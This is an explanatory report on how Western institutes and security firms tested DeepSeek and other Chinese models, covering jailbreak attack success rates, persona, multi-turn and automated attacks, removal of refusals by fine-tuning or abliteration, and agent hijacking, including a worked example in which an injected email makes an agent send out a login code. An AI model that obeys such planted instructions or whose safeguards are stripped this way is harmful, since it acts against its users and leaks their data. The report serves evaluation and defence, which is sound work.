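# Risk domains Western evaluators chose when testing DeepSeek and other Chinese AI models

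## The models, the evaluators and the kinds of test

Since January 2025, government institutes, security firms and AI developers in the United States and Britain have tested Chinese AI models, most often those of the Hangzhou company DeepSeek. Each test covers one or more risk domains, which are classes of harm such as cyberattack, biological weapons or censorship. The early tests focused on how easily users could prompt a model into giving harmful answers, what happened to users' data, and how closely the answers followed the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) line. Western developers test their own new models mainly for risks from biological weapons, cyberattack and the ability to act without human control. During 2026, the tests of Chinese models shifted somewhat towards cyberattack and biology as well.

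### From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that three computer scientists founded in 2016, according to IBM's explainer *DeepSeek*. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a large language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it answers, which helps most in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek (2025) claimed in its release notice that R1 performed on a par with o1, the reasoning model of the American company OpenAI. VentureBeat's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1* put R1's price at $0.55 per million input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged about 27 times as much for o1, at $15 and $60.

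DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify without buying it from the company. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how it responds. DeepSeek published R1's weights under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, alter and sell what it covers.

The release notice gave benchmarks, licence terms and prices, but no safety results. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains a safety report, but it includes scores recorded in April 2025, three months after the launch. In January, outsiders had to test R1 themselves to learn how it handled dangerous requests. Such gaps are common among Chinese developers. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results on 857 model releases by nine large Chinese companies and found them for 31, or 3.6%. For only nine of those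 31 were the results published at or before launch. *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (Arab48, 2026), which relays a Reuters report on the study, includes SemiAnalysis's caution that a lack of published results does not prove that no tests were run.

The spread of DeepSeek and other Chinese models gave outsiders another reason to examine them. Downloads of DeepSeek models on model-sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI is NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, found that businesses across the American economy were already using them widely and that much of this use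 was hard to track.

New models followed every few months. DeepSeek released R1-0528, a revision of R1, in May 2025 and V3.1 that August. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. On 16 July, Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service and promised to release the weights by 27 July.

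These models have stayed behind the best American ones, though estimates of the gap vary with the evaluator and the date. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 points on a composite index by the firm Artificial Analysis, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, which moved the Chinese models down slightly on the index.

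Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six much smaller "distilled" models that carry R1's name and were trained to reproduce its way of reasoning. IBM calls them "fundamentally different from R1". A headline about "DeepSeek" may refer to the full R1, a distilled model, a later revision or the phone app, and a result for one does not carry over to the others.

### Open weights, hosted access and safeguards

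Most people use a model through hosted access. They type into a website or app, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the model runs on the provider's computers. If the model's weights are open, a company, a university or a rival hosting firm can also run it on machines it controls, but this takes powerful hardware. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, has 671 billion parameters, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) describes how CAISI ran its copy of V4 Pro on data-centre processors in the cloud. Someone with a "downloaded DeepSeek" on a laptop almost certainly has one of the distilled models.

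How evaluators access a model affects which safeguards they test. Model-level safeguards are refusal behaviour that the developer trains into the model, so they are part of the weights. System-level safeguards are the filters, classifiers and monitoring that a provider runs around the model, so they are absent when somebody else hosts the weights.

Guo and colleagues describe the system-level safeguards on DeepSeek's own R1 service, which they call a risk control system. After each round of conversation, software compares the user's question with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and R1's answer to a second model, DeepSeek-V3, with a prompt that sets out eleven safety standards. V3 identifies any standards the answer breaks, and the service uses this result to decide whether to retract the answer. On DeepSeek's in-house set of 1,120 questions, 25.2% of the bare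 model's answers were unsafe, compared with 8.5% when the risk control system was on.

The paper recommends that anyone who builds a service on R1 install something similar, though the MIT License does not require them to. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that others can weaken a public model's refusals by fine-tuning it, meaning training it further on examples they choose. CAISI makes the same point about GLM-5.2, saying that a user who hosts an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, however well the model resists manipulative prompts.

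Filters complicate comparisons between Chinese and American models. In DeepSeek's own safety tables, the figures for other companies' models reflect both what those models had learned to refuse and whatever filters their providers ran. Comparing those figures with R1's results without filters therefore doesn't compare the models alone. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that when CAISI and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3, they used versions of the closed American models with system-level safeguards switched off, because they wanted to measure the most that each model could do. The public cannot use those versions.

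### One question, asked twice

Evaluators can test what a model can do, what it refuses to do, what it says unprompted, or how the product around it handles data. To illustrate all four, suppose a traveller bound for Shanghai asks DeepSeek's website how China's internet filter blocks foreign sites and how to get round it, then puts the same words to a copy of R1 that her employer runs on its own machines.

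A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when it tries. Here, it checks whether the account of the filter is technically right and whether the suggested workaround would connect. Evaluators reduce refusals as far as possible, because a refusal would otherwise count as ignorance. The website and the employer's copy should score about the same if they run the same weights with the same settings. Settings are sometimes wrong, so CAISI checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores before relying on its own installation of V4 Pro.

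**What it refuses.** The website and the copy on the employer's machines may give the traveller different results. On the website, a keyword match would send the exchange to V3, and one of V3's eleven standards forbids teaching users "how to bypass network restrictions". The service might well retract an answer that R1 had already written. The employer's machines have no second model, so the traveller keeps whatever R1 wrote. An evaluator who tested only the website would therefore mistake V3's filtering for a refusal by R1, while testing only the copy would reveal little about what the website's users can obtain. Tests of refusal also include jailbreaks, which are prompts that users write to make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

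Tests for censorship and propaganda look for opinions the user did not request and for facts the answer leaves out. For example, both versions might explain the filter correctly but add that it protects social stability, though the traveller asked for no opinion. If this slant appears in the employer's copy, DeepSeek's website filter cannot be the cause, and training is the most likely source. CAISI measures slant with its CCP alignment score, which NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* defines as the average percentage of CCP talking points that a model's answers agree with. When the model is an agent, a program that carries out tasks with software tools, evaluators also look for actions the user did not request.

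**How the product handles data.** The website sends the traveller's question to DeepSeek's servers. The employer's copy of R1 keeps the question in the building, unless someone has connected that copy to an outside service. If the employer had rented R1 from an American cloud company, the question would have gone to that company. Where the question goes doesn't depend on how R1 answers it. A bank that runs R1 on its own servers can learn nothing about the weights from an exposed database at DeepSeek, and a clean privacy record would not make R1's answers any safer.

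DeepSeek has since adopted part of this scheme. 程 (2026) reported in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that the company published a risk policy on 3 December 2026. Under the policy, DeepSeek assesses what each new model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available on a given release route reduce the risk enough. The policy covers cyberattack, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but not data handling or political slant, which took up much of the early Western testing. If a model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model in DeepSeek's reference set but falls short of the frontier, DeepSeek must test it without guardrails before releasing the weights.

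### Who runs the tests

Government institutes test models to advise their governments, chiefly on national security. The American one began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) announced that it would become CAISI, with a mandate that expressly includes "adversary" systems. CAISI remains part of NIST. UK AISI, which has also dropped "Safety" from its name in favor of "Security", had already worked with the American institute, and NIST's list of CAISI's work includes their joint tests of models before release. The institutes can build private benchmarks with other agencies, which makes it harder for developers to train for the test. They also answer to politicians, and Lutnick said in the press release for CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation that "American AI dominates".

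Security firms look for flaws an attacker could use, and they work for companies that must decide whether a product is safe to install. They were the quickest to respond to R1. By the end of January 2025, the cloud-security company Wiz had reported an exposed DeepSeek database, and Cisco and University of Pennsylvania researchers had published a jailbreak test. CrowdStrike later examined the security of the code R1 writes. These firms know how attacks happen in practice, and they sell protection against the kinds of weakness they report.

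Western developers can test a competitor's model with the tests they built for their own. In early 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran its biological weapons tests on DeepSeek's R1. Few outsiders have comparable tests in that field. Anthropic was also commenting on a rival, and it had published positions on how the United States should treat Chinese AI.

Independent evaluators and academics do not sell AI models. Universities often supply the tests that other evaluators use. Carnegie Mellon developed ExploitBench, the set of 41 browser-engine vulnerabilities on which UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, and CAISI drew 285 hacking challenges from a platform built at Arizona State University. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compares the general capabilities of models and estimates how many months separate them.

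Two of the independent groups are Chinese, and their choices make a useful comparison because the US and British governments did not set their agenda. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), though Concordia AI reports that the fee did not depend on the outcome and that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI ran its tests with and without added guardrails. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group with roots at Tsinghua University, tested V4.1 Flash-1017 through the public API without money or special access from DeepSeek, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Its chief executive, Li Xiaojian, argued in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that open-weight models give outsiders more to examine than closed ones do. His argument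 is correct about access, since CAISI needed no permission from DeepSeek to run V4 Pro on its own processors, but it also suits Chinese developers, and Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper.

The table below lists the main tests by date. "Agent hijacking" means that instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads, such as an email, make the agent carry out an attacker's task instead of its user's. "General capability" covers fields such as mathematics, science and software engineering.

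| Date | Evaluator | Model or product | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Wiz | DeepSeek's servers | Data security |
| January 2025 | Cisco, University of Pennsylvania | R1 | Jailbreaks |
| February 2025 | Anthropic | R1 | Biological weapons |
| September 2025 | CAISI at NIST | R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | Agent hijacking, jailbreaks, censorship, cyber, general capability |
| November 2025 | CrowdStrike | R1 | Insecure code |
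| December 2025 | CAISI at NIST | Kimi K2 Thinking | Censorship, cyber, general capability |
| May 2026 | CAISI at NIST | V4 Pro | Cyber, general capability |
| July 2026 | CAISI at NIST | GLM-5.2 | Cyber, biology, agent hijacking, jailbreaks, general capability |
| July 2026 | UK AISI with CAISI at NIST | Kimi K3 | Cyber |
| October 2026 | Fangcun AI, as reported in The Straits Times | V4.1 Flash-1017 | Acting beyond instructions, evading oversight, manipulation |
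| November 2026 | Concordia AI | V4 Pro 0813 | Cyber, biology, chemistry, manipulation, loss of control, jailbreaks |

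## Jailbreak tests of DeepSeek and later Chinese models

A jailbreak test starts with a set of harmful requests. The evaluator applies an attack, which rewords each request or surrounds it with other text to get past the model's refusals. A grader then decides whether each answer counts as a success. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Evaluators who choose different requests, attacks or graders can report very different rates for the same model.

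### Requests, attacks and graders

Cisco and University of Pennsylvania researchers tested R1 with 50 requests drawn at random from HarmBench, a public benchmark of 400 harmful behaviours in seven categories. The categories include cybercrime, chemical weapons, harassment and copyright violations, according to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*. Each behaviour counts equally in the overall rate, so reproducing a copyrighted text affects a model's result as much as explaining a weapon.

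Evaluators can also send the harmful requests without an attack. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares how well models resist misuse, calls the share a model then answers its baseline compliance rate. If a model answers most harmful requests without an attack, a high attack success rate reveals little about the attack. The study separately counts requests that the provider's software rejected before the model generated anything. These rejections were most common for biological requests, most of which never reached the model. Testing a model through its provider's service therefore partly measures the provider's filter.

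In one kind of jailbreak, the persona attack, the user tells the model to play a character who ignores the rules. A multi-turn attack spreads the request over several messages so that no single message looks as bad as the whole. Other attacks fill the prompt with examples of the behaviour the attacker wants. Cisco used an automated search, in which software tries many prompts on the target model to find one that works. The whole assessment cost less than $50. The team set the models' temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, to 0. At that setting a model should give nearly the same answer to the same prompt each time, which makes the results easier to reproduce.

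Cisco graded R1's answers by combining automatic refusal detection with human checks, and said its result meant that every request obtained "an affirmative answer." Some researchers use a stricter standard. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) counts an answer as a successful jailbreak only if it contains malicious content that would meaningfully advance the harm. By that standard, a model that agrees to help but writes nothing usable has resisted the attack, although a grader that looks only for refusals would count the same answer as a successful jailbreak.

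The rates also depend on how many attempts each test allows. Cisco's rate is the percentage of behaviours for which the team found a jailbreak, so a behaviour can count as a success even after several failed attempts. *AI Security Leaderboard* repeats each plain request ten times and counts the model as compliant if at least one output passes all three of its graders. If a model gives a harmful answer to a request 5% of the time, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten runs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If it does so 20% of the time, the chance is 89%. Counting this way is realistic because people can ask again, but the resulting rate is not comparable with one from a single attempt.

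### The first tests of R1

Cisco's search succeeded on all 50 requests to R1. The team ran the same test on five Western models, which SecurityWeek lists as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cisco specifies that it tested the preview version of o1. The success rate was 26% for o1 and ranged from 36% (Claude, according to the trade publication Capacity) to 96% (Llama, according to Futurism) for the others. The table below converts these percentages into counts and adds an exact 95% confidence interval for each.

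| Model | Successful attacks out of 50 | Attack success rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 | 96% | 86% to 99.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 36% | 23% to 51% |
| o1-preview | 13 | 26% | 15% to 40% |

If the attack would succeed against R1 on a proportion *p* of all the requests Cisco might have drawn, the chance of 50 successes in 50 draws is *p*⁵⁰. An exact 95% interval excludes any *p* that makes this chance smaller than 2.5%. The fiftieth root of 0.025 is 0.929, so the data are compatible with a true rate of about 93% or higher.

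R1 and Llama differ by two requests out of 50, which could easily be luck, but the 37-request gap between R1 and o1-preview is too large to be chance. A commenter on Cisco's post made a similar point from its chart, objecting that Llama and GPT-4o "don't fare much better" than R1. On this evidence, R1 was about as vulnerable to this particular attack as the weakest Western models of early 2025, and a buyer who switched from Llama to R1 would have lost little protection against it.

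The intervals account only for chance in which requests Cisco sampled. A weaker algorithm or a stricter grader could have changed all the rates by much more. The score of 50 out of 50 also doesn't measure how useful R1's answers were, because a vague paragraph about malware and a working program would both count as affirmative answers.

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The test compared finished models, so it could not show the effect of any particular training method. Llama's result also counts against the idea, because Meta was not short of money and its model still complied with 48 requests. Another commenter proposed that DeepSeek had put little effort into safety, and Cisco's data fit that explanation at least as well.

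Other security firms published findings on DeepSeek at about the same time, most in forms that are harder to compare. All of these firms sell security products or services. Cisco does too, and its AI Defense product uses a testing method similar to the one Cisco used on R1.

The threat-intelligence company KELA reported that an old persona attack, which OpenAI had patched in its recent models, still worked on R1. Fortune (2025) relayed KELA's claim that its researchers had obtained ransomware and detailed instructions for making toxins and explosives. These examples come without a sample size, so they show that the attack can work on R1 but not how often it does. Developers can train a model to resist a published attack, but if KELA was right, DeepSeek had not done so for one that its main rival had already fixed. KELA also thought it dangerous that DeepSeek displayed R1's reasoning to the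 user. A grader who reads only the final answer would miss harmful details in that reasoning.

Enkrypt AI, which sells safety testing for AI models, compared R1 with o1. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published the firm's account, in which 78% of cybersecurity tests succeeded against R1. Enkrypt AI also calculated that R1 was 4.5 times as likely as o1 to produce hacking tools, and stated in its headline that R1 was 11 times as likely to generate harmful content. Such multiples can mislead without the underlying rates. A model that gives harmful answers 11% of the time is 11 times as likely to do so as one with a rate of 1%, but it still refuses or deflects most requests.

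One of Enkrypt AI's examples shows why the grader's standard matters. The firm reported that R1 explained in detail how mustard gas reacts with DNA, and called this a clear biosecurity threat. Toxicology textbooks describe the same reaction, and knowing it is not enough to make the gas. R1 may have given more dangerous answers elsewhere in the test, but this one is weak evidence that it would help someone make a weapon.

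*Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, tests three jailbreak techniques on DeepSeek models. Unit 42 had recently published two of them, Deceptive Delight and Bad Likert Judge; the third, Crescendo, is an older multi-turn attack. The team described its bypass rates as "significant" and stressed that the attacks took little or no expertise. It chose these techniques because they had already succeeded against other companies' models, so their success against DeepSeek does not by itself show that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak.

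AppSOC published failure rates for R1 by category. HotHardware's *DeepSeek Test Exposes A Nightmare Of Security And Harmful Content Flaws* lists 93% for generating malware, 86% for prompt injection, 81% for hallucinations, 72% for supply-chain attacks and 68% for toxicity. HotHardware averaged the rates for AppSOC's six categories to get an overall failure rate of 81.8%. Only part of that average concerns jailbreaks, because a hallucination, a false statement that the model presents as fact, can occur when the user has asked for nothing harmful.

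Qualys tested only a small distilled version of R1. Among these early studies, Cisco's allows the best comparison between models, because Cisco gave the same requests to R1 and five named competitors. R1 did worse than most of them.

### CAISI's comparison in September 2025

The US government's first test came eight months later. NIST reported that R1-0528, the revised R1, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models in the evaluation.

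Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives more detail from the full evaluation. CAISI used jailbreaks that were already public, and the requests included phishing and steps for making malware. DeepSeek's models gave detailed harmful answers in 95% to 100% of tests, compared with 5% to 12% for the American models. The word "detailed" suggests that CAISI's grader looked for content as well as the absence of a refusal. CAISI's later description of its methods explains why: a model may respond to a jailbreak with text that contains no useful information.

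CAISI also ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, without DeepSeek's website filter. It could reach GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4, which are closed models, only through hosted services, and any filters on those services could have contributed to the low American figure. The comparison is what a company choosing between a self-hosted DeepSeek model and a hosted American one would want, but it does not compare the models alone.

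In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford, who makes "uncensored" open models, complained that CAISI's evaluation relied on private benchmarks that nobody else could reproduce and left out other open models such as Llama and Mistral, as well as early American models like GPT-3. He believed that open models have weaker safeguards than closed ones, and that DeepSeek had simply spent less on safety training.

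Hartford's complaint about private benchmarks is fair within limits, but he overstated his case on open models. One of CAISI's four American reference models was gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI has published, and Hartford called its larger version "hilariously easy to jailbreak". However, NIST's announcement gives one combined jailbreak figure for the American models, so it doesn't show how far gpt-oss differed from the closed ones. Cisco's 96% figure for Llama suggests he was right to want more open models in the comparison. Including early American models would have mattered less, since a company choosing a model in 2025 would not have considered GPT-3.

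American models also vary widely. In 2026 Cisco tested 15 closed models from Western developers and found attack success rates from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts, and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest single-prompt rate, which rose to 11.16% for multi-turn attacks. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% to 24.68%, and the rates for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and one configuration of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast both rose by more than 54 percentage points. But Amazon's three Nova models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts.

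Cisco used much larger samples than in the R1 test, sending each model 2,006 single prompts and running 1,456 multi-turn conversations across the group. Even so, a single setting could change a model's result. Grok's multi-turn rate was 44.83 points lower with reasoning mode on. An evaluator comparing a Chinese model with "American models" could therefore report a wide gap or almost none, depending on the American model, setting and kind of attack chosen.

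Strong enough attacks succeed against Western models nearly as often as against R1. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) reports earlier results in which TEMPEST, an automated multi-turn attack that explores many branches of a conversation and adapts its strategy, succeeded 97% to 100% of the time against GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. CAISI's comparison is less affected by this problem because it used a common attack that most of the American models withstood. The gap between 94% and 8% is good evidence that someone with a publicly known prompt and no special skill could get much more from R1-0528 than from the American models as their providers served them.

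### GLM-5.2 and other later models

DeepSeek's later models did better on some tests. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) evaluated two of them on harmful requests in six categories, including privacy, illegal activity and hate, with and without jailbreaks. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave unsafe responses to 0.33% of the plain requests and 9.60% of the jailbreaks. For V3.2-Speciale, a variant that DeepSeek tuned for hard reasoning problems, the rates were 11.67% and 45.33%.

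Adversa AI, another security firm, ranked models on one attack that fills a prompt with examples, making about 250 attempts on each model. Chinese and American models are mixed together in the middle of the ranking. The attack succeeded on 20.0% of attempts against both Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Amazon's Nova Pro, and on 16.8% against OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The intervals for Kimi (15.5% to 25.4%) and GPT-5.1 (12.7% to 21.9%) overlap, so the ranking gives little reason to call either model safer against this attack. The wide gap CAISI found in 2025 does not hold for every pair of Chinese and American models.

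The most careful public test of a later Chinese model is in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, covering planning attacks, developing exploits and payloads, carrying out sabotage and evading common defences. Many cyber tasks have innocent uses, such as a security professional testing her own network, so CAISI gave each request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose.

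CAISI first gave the model the requests without a jailbreak. It then tried 30 public jailbreaks and reported the result for the one that worked best on that model. Other AI models graded whether each answer fully complied with the request. A second measure was the share of relevant keywords each answer contained, based on a separate rubric for each question.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, with or without the best jailbreak. The jailbreak also tended to reduce the relevant detail in its answers, making them less useful to an attacker. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was potentially more robust against jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 without any added filter, while the American models in the same tests had the filters used in their public versions, so a provider's filter cannot explain GLM-5.2's refusals.

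Chinese models may well have improved a lot within about a year, but the difference between this result and the 94% for R1-0528 does not measure that improvement. Z.ai and DeepSeek are different companies, and CAISI changed its attack and described a different set of requests. The change of attack, at least, should have made the later test harder to pass, because an attacker who picks the best of 30 jailbreaks will usually do better than one who uses a single common technique.

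Thirty requests is also a small sample. Each one moves the rate by 3.3 percentage points, and by the calculation used for R1, a model that refused all 30 could still have a true compliance rate of nearly 12%. All 30 also concerned cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models did, and it never refused when CAISI had it develop exploits as an agent in tasks that weren't openly malicious in their wording.

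CAISI used only public jailbreaks against these safeguards, and a determined attacker can develop new ones. FAR.AI, a research organisation, reports in its *Security Stress Test* that DeepSeek V4 Pro blocked every direct harmful request, but three attack strategies succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. One of them was a public jailbreak, and none required advanced knowledge of machine learning. FAR.AI ran all the attacks through DeepSeek's official API, so any safeguards on that service did not stop them.

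V4 Pro also kept almost all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding after FAR.AI jailbroke it. CAISI had found the opposite tendency in GLM-5.2, where jailbreaks often made the answers less detailed. Both the models and the attacks differed, so it is hard to say which accounts for the contrast. But the results show that evaluators need to grade the quality of an answer separately from the model's willingness to give one, because a jailbreak that always succeeds but ruins the answers may be less dangerous than one that succeeds half the time and leaves them intact.

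V4 Pro's perfect score on direct requests also shows that a baseline test reveals little about resistance to attack. A company that checked the model by asking a few dangerous questions directly would have seen only refusals.

### When users can remove the safeguards

The main objection to all these tests is that anyone with a model's weights can remove its refusals without a jailbreak. They can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing, or use "abliteration", which means finding the internal activity that leads to refusals and editing the weights to suppress it. CAISI accepts the objection and describes its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound, because they measure only how easily users can misuse the model by prompting it.

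A jailbreak test measures how often a model complies under the best attack the evaluator tried. A real attacker can use the same attack or any other method, including changing the weights, so he can do at least as well as the evaluator. The measured compliance rate is therefore the minimum a capable attacker could obtain, and the refusal rate is the most protection the safeguards could give against him. If GLM-5.2 refuses nine requests in ten, for example, that does not mean nine attackers in ten will fail.

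There is good evidence that refusals are easy to remove. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) called R1's guardrails "illusory and easily removed" two weeks after its release. They reached the same conclusion about other open-weight models and about GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, three closed models whose providers let customers fine-tune them. The provider of a closed model can inspect customers' training examples or withdraw the fine-tuning service, but DeepSeek cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

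Attackers don't all have to remove a model's refusals themselves, because one skilled person can do it for thousands of others. Hartford publishes models such as Dolphin with the refusals already removed, and anyone who can run an ordinary open model can run these. For an organised group that wants help with a cyberattack, the difference between R1-0528's 94% and a much lower rate is therefore probably small. The model's capability once it stops refusing matters more.

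Most people who use an open-weight model are not trying to misuse it, though, and its default behaviour still matters to them. Suppose a shop uses GLM-5.2 to run the chat window on its website. The shop has no reason to remove the model's refusals, and its customers can only type into the window. If a customer pastes in a public jailbreak, the model's own training may be all that keeps a harmful answer from appearing under the shop's name. Futurism quoted DJ Sampath, a Cisco vice-president, making this argument about R1. He said that jailbreaks in important systems increase a company's liability and business risk.

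Default safeguards may also matter for criminals with little skill. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites researchers at the security firm Check Point, who confirmed that criminal networks were using DeepSeek to write malware that steals passwords and payment data. CSIS attributes this to weak guardrails together with open weights. The report does not establish how many of these criminals would have given up if the models had refused more often, or how much worse their malware would have been without AI. If some criminals use whichever tool is easiest, stronger safeguards would hinder them even though experts could still get around them.

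A deployer can also add safeguards. DeepSeek's filter cut the share of unsafe answers from R1 by about two thirds on the company's own questions. Hartford, though hostile to CAISI's report, advises anyone building a product to test the model and to run a second model that screens prompts and answers. Others can also change the weights, either to strengthen refusals or to remove them. Huawei and Zhejiang University produced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which by Huawei's own account, as reported by Ticong, blocks nearly all common threats. A jailbreak test of the bare weights is a sensible place for a company to start when deciding how much protection to add, provided it tests the version it will run.

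## Agent hijacking and insecure code

A company that builds software on a Chinese model faces risks even when none of its users try to jailbreak the model. Outsiders can hijack the company's agent by hiding instructions in material it reads, and the model may write code that leaves the company's systems open to attack. CAISI has tested how easily attackers can hijack agents that run on Chinese models, and the security firm CrowdStrike has tested whether politically sensitive words lead R1 to write less secure code.

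### How a hijacking test works

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* attributes hijacking to the lack of separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. An agent's model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and, for example, the contents of an email as one body of text.

A manager might ask an agent to read her email and list tomorrow's meetings. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request to the surrounding software, in this case to fetch her recent messages. The software fetches them and adds them to the model's input. One message, from a stranger, looks like meeting notes, but halfway down it contains an instruction to find the latest login code in the inbox and send it to an outside address. A model that resists the attack ignores the instruction and lists the meetings, while a hijacked model makes two more tool calls, to search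 for the code and to email it. The hijacked model may then list the meetings as well, so the manager notices nothing.

In a test, the evaluator invents the mailbox and writes the attacker's message. CAISI calls the manager's request the user task and the attacker's request the injection task. An agent counts as hijacked if it completes the injection task, which in this case means sending the code. A useless agent that stopped working whenever it opened an email would look perfectly secure by this measure.

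Measured hijacking rates depend heavily on the attack. In experiments published in January 2025, CAISI used AgentDojo, a public framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, travel booking, Slack and banking. The strongest existing attack hijacked agents running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of workspace cases. CAISI and UK AISI then wrote attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded in 81% of cases on user tasks they had not used while writing it. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been one of the most resistant models in AgentDojo's own results, so a low hijacking rate may only mean that nobody has yet tailored an attack to the model.

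Averages can also hide differences between injection tasks. CAISI tried five, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, rising to 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. But the success rate for running a malicious script matters far more to a company than the rate for sending a harmless email.

### CAISI's 2025 results for DeepSeek

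In September 2025, NIST reported that agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running on American frontier models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login credentials.

Like Enkrypt AI's multiples for R1, this ratio means little without the underlying rates, which the announcement does not give. The rates could be 1% and 12%, or 8% and 96%. Because no rate can exceed 100%, the American average was at most 8.3% if CAISI compared average rates.

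Press accounts of the full evaluation give some of the missing rates. Ticong reported that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, about nine times the 4% rate for the American models. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model produced none.

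The gaps are also large in absolute terms. If an attacker sent 100 emails asking for a login code, an agent on R1 would try to comply with about 37, and an agent on one of the American models with about four. Four in 100 is still too many for a company whose agent reads thousands of messages from strangers. The ratio between the models' risks also shrinks if the attacker can try again. The table below shows the chance of at least one success, assuming attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

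| Attempts | American models | R1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 37% | 9.3 |
| 5 | 18% | 90% | 4.9 |
| 25 | 64% | over 99.9% | 1.6 |

Real attempts are not independent. In CAISI's experiment, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. Some attacks evidently fail however often the attacker repeats them. The table therefore probably exaggerates how fast the risk grows, though persistent attackers will still succeed more often than those who try once.

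CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. Participants succeeded at least once against every model, but far more often against some than others, and more capable models were not always more robust.

Attacks that succeeded on robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true. An evaluator who develops attacks on a weak model and then tries them on a strong one will therefore tend to exaggerate the gap between them. Looking for the best attack on each model is fairer.

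### HijackEval and GLM-5.2

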